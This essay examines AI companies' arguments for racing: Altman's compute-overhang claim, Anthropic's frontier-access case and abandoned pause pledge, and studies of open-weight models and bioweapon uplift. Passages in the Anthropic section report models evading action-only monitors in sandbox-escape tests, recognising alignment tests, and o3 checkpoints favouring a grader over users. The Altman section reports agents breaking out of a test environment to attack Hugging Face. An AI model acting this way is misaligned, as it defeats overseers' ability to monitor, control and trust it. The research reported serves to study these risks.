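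A month later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman denied ever saying that he was raising $7 trillion. But he called compute "maybe the most precious commodity in the world" and said people should invest heavily in making more of it. About five minutes later, he said that short timelines with a slow takeoff were still the safest combination. He did not mention the overhang, which had been his reason for expecting the two to go together. Fridman didn't ask about it, so the omission is only weak evidence that Altman had dropped the premise.

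OpenAI's ambitions have grown since then. Blue Spoon Consulting's *What Hath Sam Wrought?* quotes a journalist's report that Altman told employees the company aimed to build 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, at a cost of more than $10 trillion. A consultant's blog is a weak source for these figures, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI could not reach its goal by buying idle chips, and manufacturers would have to expand enormously.

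### Whether the two positions can be reconciled

One defence is that people mean different things by "overhang". If it means only idle chips, new chips don't add to it as long as AI companies use them immediately. Developers would see what each addition did and could stop if something went wrong. This definition makes Altman's wording consistent, but it gives up much of the safety he promised. The danger comes from compute growing faster than people can learn to manage what it produces, which a huge building programme can cause even if every chip is in use.

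Others use "overhang" for the gap between the compute the first AGI needs and the much smaller amount a better design would need. The first AGI, or its makers, could use that gap to improve quickly. On this definition too, more chips leave more room for a fast takeoff, because an improved design could run on all of them.

Another defence is that the chips might be built anyway. Nvidia's profits already gave rivals a strong incentive to make more, so Altman's project might have changed who owned the factories more than how many there were. This defence is more plausible for a modest project than for one costing 13 times annual chip sales. It also makes the original argument more urgent, because if compute will grow quickly whatever OpenAI does, so will the overhang. But Altman would then need to explain why he was trying to speed up that growth.

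A reader of Lovely's article suggested that Altman wanted special chips to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors and in control at critical moments. Another replied that the plan sounded more like an effort to make chips plentiful for everybody. The reported aim of easing the chip shortage supports the second interpretation.

Finally, Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, and Lovely ended his article by inviting him to say so. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later stopped expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden breakthrough and began to describe a continuous process of small improvements. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff regardless of spare compute has less reason to worry about it. But that revision can't easily explain the expansion that followed, because Altman has since become more worried about speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*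 quotes him as saying that there will be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and that he finds this stressful. By the 2023 reasoning, a faster takeoff would be a reason to want less spare compute.

Another reader of Lovely's article proposed that Altman simply thinks faster progress is good, perhaps because he gives more weight to people alive today, who could benefit from AI in their lifetimes, than to future generations. That is a respectable moral view, and it doesn't imply bad faith. But if it was his real reason for hurrying all along, the overhang argument was at most an additional reason, and refuting that argument would not have slowed OpenAI down.

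### Spending a lead on safety

A related argument is that moving faster now leaves more time for safety later. In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to get safety right. For example, when AI starts rapidly improving itself, the country could do extra work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country 12 months ahead can pause for nearly that long without being overtaken, whereas one two weeks ahead can hardly pause at all. Aschenbrenner also hoped that the United States could use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

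Rendall and colleagues object that the argument assumes whoever leads the race would consider safety important. They write that Trump's administration has announced that it intends to achieve global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack before the United States built superintelligence. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly on it could empower a dictator in the United States.

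Racing also uses up some of the time it is meant to save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race brings AGI forward by 12 months and gives the winner a six-month lead. If the winner is certain to spend the whole lead on safety, the world loses 12 early months and gains six late ones, so the race helps if a late month is worth more than two early ones. If there is only a one in four chance that the winner will spend the lead this way, the expected gain falls to a month and a half, and a late month must be worth more than eight early ones. Rendall and colleagues add that a race diverts resources from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Both effects would raise the required figure further.

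Leading AI companies do sometimes use their lead to delay a release or pause training. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept a Mythos-class model from the public for four months, and that OpenAI paused some training after a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. These examples are encouraging, but the delays were short, and both companies chose when to stop.

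Governments have a worse record so far of using a lead to make time for safety. When Trump called off his order on pre-release testing in May 2026, he spoke of America's lead as something to protect, although a 90-day review would have used up only a little of it. Leaders who have just won a race by treating every delay as a danger may find it hard to see the benefit of slowing down.

### Keeping a premise when it becomes costly

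The overhang argument shows why it is useful to check whether speakers keep a premise once it counts against their own plans. In 2023 Altman's premise favoured building AGI quickly, which OpenAI already wanted to do, so his stating it revealed little about how much it mattered to him. But the premise counted against the chip project. Someone whose strategy really depended on keeping spare compute low would have had a strong reason to avoid the project, or at least to explain why it was an exception.

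OpenAI did accept, in writing, some implications that went against its commercial interests. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models, and that they would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. But such a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide the time has not come yet. In a 2023 response, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared the post to an imaginary statement by ExxonMobil, in which the company promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

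The strength of the chip plan as evidence about Altman depends on how likely a sincere believer in the overhang argument would have been to pursue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% for someone whose strategy rests on the argument and 50% for someone who merely finds the argument useful. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a listener who started at 50% should become about 83% confident that Altman merely found the argument useful. If the defences above justify raising the 10% to 30%, the listener should be only about 63% confident.

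Even the higher figure would not show that he lied, since people who rationalise believe their own reasons. Alexander concluded that OpenAI cares about safety, but only to the extent that safety doesn't slow its scaling.

OpenAI has more recently argued for speed while stating the limits of its case more clearly. In September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. The conclusion resembles Altman's, but the main reason is now different. Kahn calls the argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It can still make sense for one company if its rivals will continue regardless. But every company can make the same argument, and each then builds some of the AI that the others need to defend against.

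Pachocki seems aware of the problem. He wrote that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. These statements go against his employer's commercial interests, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an argument that only supports going faster. OpenAI's conduct is a harder test, and in mid-August it was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

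Altman's plan to greatly increase the world's supply of chips is hard to reconcile with his argument that OpenAI should hurry to avoid a dangerous compute overhang. If spare compute makes takeoff dangerous, the plan is dangerous too, and if it doesn't, the overhang gives OpenAI no reason to hurry. This inconsistency doesn't settle whether an overhang is dangerous, because Altman's conduct has no effect on how quickly AI would improve if developers suddenly had five times as many chips.

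Altman's critics should face the same test. Anyone who uses the overhang argument against his chip plan has to accept that it also counts against pausing AI training while factories keep making chips. They can respond by calling for limits on chip production as well. Much less spare compute would then build up during a pause, though improvements in algorithms could still accumulate.

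## The claim that safety research needs companies at the frontier

Anthropic's frontier-access argument for building frontier models doesn't depend on a compute overhang. The argument is that useful safety research needs frontier models, and so needs safety-minded companies that build them. This is convenient for Anthropic because it makes the company's business necessary to its mission. It also helps with recruitment, since researchers who fear AI can feel justified in taking well-paid jobs building it.

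Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why research on smaller models is not enough. First, the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Third, researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow, because they are worried about future models. Fourth, if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models. A footnote adds that querying someone else's model is not enough, because some research involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

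The argument combines three claims:

1. Some safety problems appear only in frontier models, or are much worse in them.
2. Researchers need access to frontier models to study those problems.
3. A safety-minded organisation must therefore build frontier models and sell them.

Evidence that frontier models have special problems does not establish that Anthropic has to build those models. Crash investigators need access to the newest airliners, but can get it without running an airline. In two consecutive sentences, *Core views* moves from the need for frontier research to the need for an institution that works with large models and prioritises safety. It later argues separately that such an institution is needed to build up the practical knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

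### From a reason to build to a reason not to pause

The 2023 essay described frontier research as necessary but risky. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. The company had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

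That September Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It gave three reasons: its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions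 to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would persuade him when he heard it, and a pledge made in advance likewise protects against reasons that seem good only once stopping has become expensive.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Access to frontier models, which in 2023 was a reason to build them despite the danger of speeding up the field, had by 2026 also become a reason not to stop. When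 Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it may count its contribution to safety research among the benefits. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve.

Anthropic has also tied safety to commercial success. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as showing that it is possible "to build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies compete on safety in a "race to the top". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei said the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. This argument is about influence, and it could be right even if small models were adequate for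 research.

### Problems that get worse in newer models

The best recent evidence that frontier models have special problems comes from research on monitoring. Developers often use a second AI model that reads a model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and tries to block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) examined models that the AI Security Institute tested before release and tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

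The AI Security Institute's summary of findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that newer models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

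Researchers who had only small, old models could not have measured this decline. But successive models differ in training as well as capability, so a trend across models does not show what caused the decline.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) came closer to identifying a cause. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, carried out the study with OpenAI. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which rewarded the model when a grader scored its output highly and included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Because the versions came from one run, differences between model families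 cannot explain the result.

These findings are also a reason to slow down. If each generation of models is harder to oversee, building the next one gives researchers a better model to study but also a harder problem to solve. Amodei's September essay itself called for slower progress in capabilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

### When safety scores measure capability

A company that builds frontier models can also appear to make progress on safety without working on it specifically. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for about three-quarters of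 the variation, so they treated it as a measure of general capability.

Next they compared models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was about −0.9 for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where more capable models ranked as less safe because they knew more. It was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

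A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities. It is good if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, but a developer would get much of that improvement just by making models more capable, so presenting it as a result of safety research is misleading. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Some of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, now one of Anthropic's harshest critics, but other researchers can check the correlations.

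The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, so its exact figures may not hold today. Later work has paid more attention to problems that a developer could not expect to fix merely by training a more capable model. The reward-seeking and monitoring results are both examples.

The study also bears on an old dispute about whether Anthropic's work on making models both safer and more useful, such as training them on human feedback, "really" was safety research. *Core views* defends this work and acknowledges that people in the field disagree. To show that it was safety research, a company would have to show that its models became safer than greater capability alone would have made them.

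### What kind of access the research needed

Neither the AI Security Institute nor Apollo builds frontier models, but the Institute tested the newest ones before their release. The researchers in the o3 study needed unfinished versions of that model, which only OpenAI had, but they didn't need a frontier model, since o3 was more than a year old by July 2026. The two projects needed different kinds of access, which Anthropic's argument treats as the same.

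| Task | Access it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what the newest models can do or hide | Use of the model before release, including its written reasoning | Outside testers, if the developer agrees |
| Find out how training produces a bad tendency | Versions from different stages of training, and the means to retrain them | The developer, or outsiders working with it |
| Examine a model's internal workings | The model's parameters | The developer, or anyone with an open-weight model |
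| Put safeguards into a product | Control over training and release | The developer |

According to the footnote in *Core views*, some kinds of work required in-house systems. Outsiders with enough compute can now do those kinds of work with open-weight models. The best of these models are some months behind the frontier, and that delay matters more when progress is fast. At the rate METR reported in November, a model seven months behind would manage tasks only about a quarter as long as those a frontier model could. Outsiders who relied on open-weight models might therefore not see a problem until some time after it had appeared inside a company.

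Outside testers are in a weaker position than employees because they usually depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only when both a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut important information from the public version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. These rules are useful, but Anthropic can change them.

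Governments could require much deeper access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines a law Amodei proposed in November 2026 that would place evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's share-sale documents, concludes that the company will let such evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wants scrutiny, because evaluators with that much access could embarrass it. The proposal also weakens the frontier-access argument, because if independent researchers could work inside every frontier company, safety research would depend much less on one of those companies being especially careful.

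Even full access does not guarantee useful results. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological work more dangerous. The result was ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The researchers were short of time, and competition at the frontier leaves them with even less.

### Whether the organisation has to sell its models

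If a safety-minded organisation must build frontier models, it probably has to sell them too. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. No research charity has close to that much money, and investors who supply it expect a return. The claim that building frontier models requires selling them is therefore much stronger than the claim that needing access to them requires building them.

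A company can still study advanced models for a while without selling them. Anthropic studied Claude in 2022 without selling it. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Existing products still bring in money during such a pause, and the company can keep studying models that it doesn't release.

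The best evidence for having a careful company in the market is its influence on others. GovAI reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. According to GovAI, these frameworks also helped form the basis of laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also says that its own policy led it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that some competitors now use similar ones. An outside laboratory could have invented such filters but not put them into a product that millions of people use.

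It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Governments were becoming interested in AI safety in 2023 for other reasons, and companies had their own reasons to look responsible. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But Anthropic's example can also weaken other companies' safety practices. The original pause pledge was part of what made that example impressive, and other companies can now copy Anthropic's decision to remove it.

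### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Some critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. They contrast this with its later releases, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which Anthropic presented as advances on the frontier. They say the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

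The company's 2023 essay, *Core views*, is less definite than the promise these critics describe. It says that Anthropic generally kept its capabilities research private because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it held Claude back while the model was further ahead of public ones. A reader could easily infer a policy of staying behind the leaders. But the essay does not promise this, and it also says that safety-conscious researchers must not end up working only on systems "far behind the frontier".

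Anthropic has responded by defending its record as a whole. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune the company remains true to its vision. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, listing in October the sacrifices the company had made for caution, included refusing to serve firms under Chinese control and delaying Mythos. Neither decision establishes what the company's leaders said in private several years earlier.

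Both sides may be describing the same conversations accurately. An executive can describe a current intention not to advance the frontier, and a potential investor or employee can hear a commitment. The vagueness would have been convenient for Anthropic, since it reassured supporters who feared a race while leaving the company free to change course. But people can also remember a statement as firmer than it was after they fall out with the person who made it. A written record from the time would be much better evidence than either side's memory.

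The dispute over the pause pledge is easier to judge because Anthropic had published the pledge. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document, and it announced the change openly. The critics have the stronger case, because announcing a change to a commitment is not the same as keeping it.

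### Whether insiders can judge the risk

Critics also doubt that people at a frontier company can fairly estimate the danger of its work. In *Anthropic*, notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. Those incentives have since grown. NPR reports that each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though the shares are surely very unequal. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that these stakes could influence how staff approach safety decisions.

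For Anthropic employees who want their work to matter, the convenient belief is that AI is dangerous but can be made safe. *Core views* describes a range of possible futures. If safety turns out to be easy, what Anthropic does matters much less, as the company acknowledges. If safety is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's work is most valuable in between, where the danger is serious but a large research effort can overcome it.

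The debating experiments suggest that arguing for a position might move someone's estimate of the risk of disaster by a few percentage points. That could change the mind of someone nearly undecided about whether to build, but not of someone who thought disaster almost certain. Departures may have a larger effect. When the most worried employees leave, the average estimate among those who remain falls even if nobody changes their mind. The researcher Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns and later joined protesters outside its headquarters.

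Axios reported in November that employees were worried about their companies' unreleased models, which counts against the idea that stock options have simply silenced doubt. The critics also have positions to defend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". It is unclear how representative those researchers are.

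### What would happen if Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's main answer to its critics is that if it left the frontier, less careful companies would take its place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it. Developers choose what safeguards to add, how well to examine a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. The events of 2022 give this answer some support, since Anthropic kept Claude private and the commercial race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

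A careful company that competes may reach the most dangerous systems before a careless one does, but another strong competitor also leaves everybody less time for safety work. Competing lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the first effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company competes and gets there first half the time, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the added pressure raises both risks by a third, to about 13% and 27%, the average returns to 20%, and competing has not reduced the risk.

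The answer was stronger when Anthropic trailed its rivals, who could have carried on as before if it had quit. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company warning about a race is now winning it. The Center for AI Safety and other signatories of a November statement go further, saying Anthropic is racing to be first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control (text in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). If a leader quits, its rivals have one less company to chase and might slow down.

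Anthropic's policy does include a promise to delay development and deployment if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month, in which case the promise would hardly ever apply.

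## The claim that open-weight models help people make biological weapons

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. People who want to restrict such models often argue that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. This argument is convenient for companies that sell access to closed models, because free models compete with theirs. It also suits safety campaigners, since legislators need no technical knowledge to fear a man-made pandemic.

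Whether the argument is sound depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search. A model that provides only what a search engine would find adds little danger. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who have only the web.

### What the 2023 papers tested

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a lot of relevant information, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues wrote that their results "demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks". But no group worked with a search engine alone,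 and the students could search the web on their own devices during the hour. In their methods section, the researchers call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise".

The students would probably have found alarming information whether or not chatbots were any better than web search, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The exercise should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of uplift, though it did show that the chatbots' safeguards were weak.

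That autumn some of the same researchers held a hackathon, which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants made openly malicious requests to the ordinary version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and to a version the researchers had tuned to stop refusing. Comparing the two can show the effect of removing a model's safeguards, but not how much the model helps beyond what people can already find on the web. Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. One of them later wrote in an online discussion that the team had considered beforehand whether to include a group with only web access, and decided against it. This author agreed that such a group would have made the study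 much more rigorous, but still thought the conclusion about future models was right.

### Where the citations led

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tried to find out how much evidence lay behind the policy debate. 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in one prominent policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), back to their sources.

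Some of the citations only gave background on what AI could do. Others led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours probing its models. It judged that models without safeguards could help a malicious person more than web access alone, though probably only slightly, and that the effect might become serious within two to three years. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence in the set but pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could see the data.

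The remaining citations led to two papers. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, contained arguments but no experiment, and it left open whether chatbots were better teachers than search engines. The other was the MIT classroom exercise, which Sandbrink had also cited. The Center for AI Safety had cited the exercise too, to support its unqualified claim that AI "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". A reader who saw all these documents could easily have thought that several independent studies agreed.

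1a3orn also asked whether a lack of knowledge was what stopped people from making such weapons. If the main obstacle is getting materials or doing the laboratory work, even a model that is an excellent tutor removes only a small part of the difficulty.

The essay was less fair in describing Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open-weight models. They had written that current AI arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, and had recommended that developers hold back some future models, "at least initially". After readers objected, 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction. But Seger and colleagues had still cited the classroom exercise as evidence of what models could do, and it was poor evidence.

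The essay's most serious accusation concerned Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported work on chip export controls. It had funded many of the organisations in this chain of citations. 1a3orn thought the foundation might have paid for honest research that happened to lack a control group, or might have got the "science" it wanted for footnotes. The pattern of grants fits both explanations.

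Another reason researchers in the field published so little was that the details might help an attacker. Rocco Casagrande, whose team tested models for Anthropic with several dozen questions about weapons development, gave only a "high-level summary" in a written statement to the Senate. That caution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from correcting an expert who has misread secret evidence.

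### The first comparisons with web search

The first two controlled studies appeared within a week of each other in January 2024. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play attackers and write plans. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, there were 15 teams of three people, all with web access. In each of four scenarios, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot.

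RAND reported that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to AI CERTs, plans written with AI help scored on average 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a trivial difference. Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, and thinks it may be overstated because the teams only wrote plans.

The study was also too small to support the stronger version. If teams' scores had a standard deviation of one point, the true difference would have had to be nearly two points for a comparison of eight teams with AI and four without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, Open Philanthropy had funded RAND, so the result is evidence against the suspicion that research it funded could only produce alarming findings.

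OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the web. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI called the improvement "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Advocates of restriction could accurately quote the word "uplift", and their opponents the word "mild".

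### Stricter safeguards in 2025

Models got much better at biology over the following year. One measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even within the experts' own specialities. The test compares models with experts, so it can't show whether a novice would know what to ask a model or be able to act on the answer.

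Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But they note that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

OpenAI took similar precautions. In June 2025 its head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI soon gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The company said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. This is a good reason to act under uncertainty, but safeguards chosen this way are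 evidence of what the companies feared and only weak evidence that their models gave real attackers much help.

### Two trials with different answers

The best evidence so far came in February 2026, from two studies whose results seem to conflict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the web (77 people) or only the web (76 people). The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

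Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the web group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

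Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the web group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users.

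Over the eight weeks, people who had the AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. Experts had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the time limit may explain part of that gap. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

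| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the web alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Write an attack plan | No measurable difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Answer questions about creating a threat | Slightly more accurate, not statistically significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Solve written and computer-based problems | About four times as accurate |
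| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

Both 2026 results could be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain only by practice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the laboratory participants' conversations with the AI and found another cause: the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

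This makes the laboratory result a poor guide to current models, since a developer can correct bad advice more easily than a novice can acquire years of practice. Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues write that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. SecureBio has warned about this danger since 2023 and would look prescient if it proved serious, which is a reason to run a new trial in which novices follow the better advice in a laboratory.

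### The opposite claim is convenient too

Companies that release open-weight models benefit if people believe the models give no more help than a web search. At a Senate forum in September 2023, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his engineers had got Llama 2 to explain how to make a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had released the model, replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube, according to two senators who were there. Harris said this was untrue. Both men's claims depended on how the model's answer compared with what was available online, but neither is reported to have offered such a comparison.

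1a3orn's essay has the same weakness in one place. 1a3orn concluded after "a handful of Google searches" that most of the alarming information from the classroom exercise was easy to find online, but someone who already knows the answers can search much more efficiently than a novice. The novices in the web-only condition of Zhang and colleagues' study had ample time and still did far worse than those with AI, so the claim that models add nothing to web search is now false for written problems. It might still be nearly true for laboratory work with mid-2025 models.

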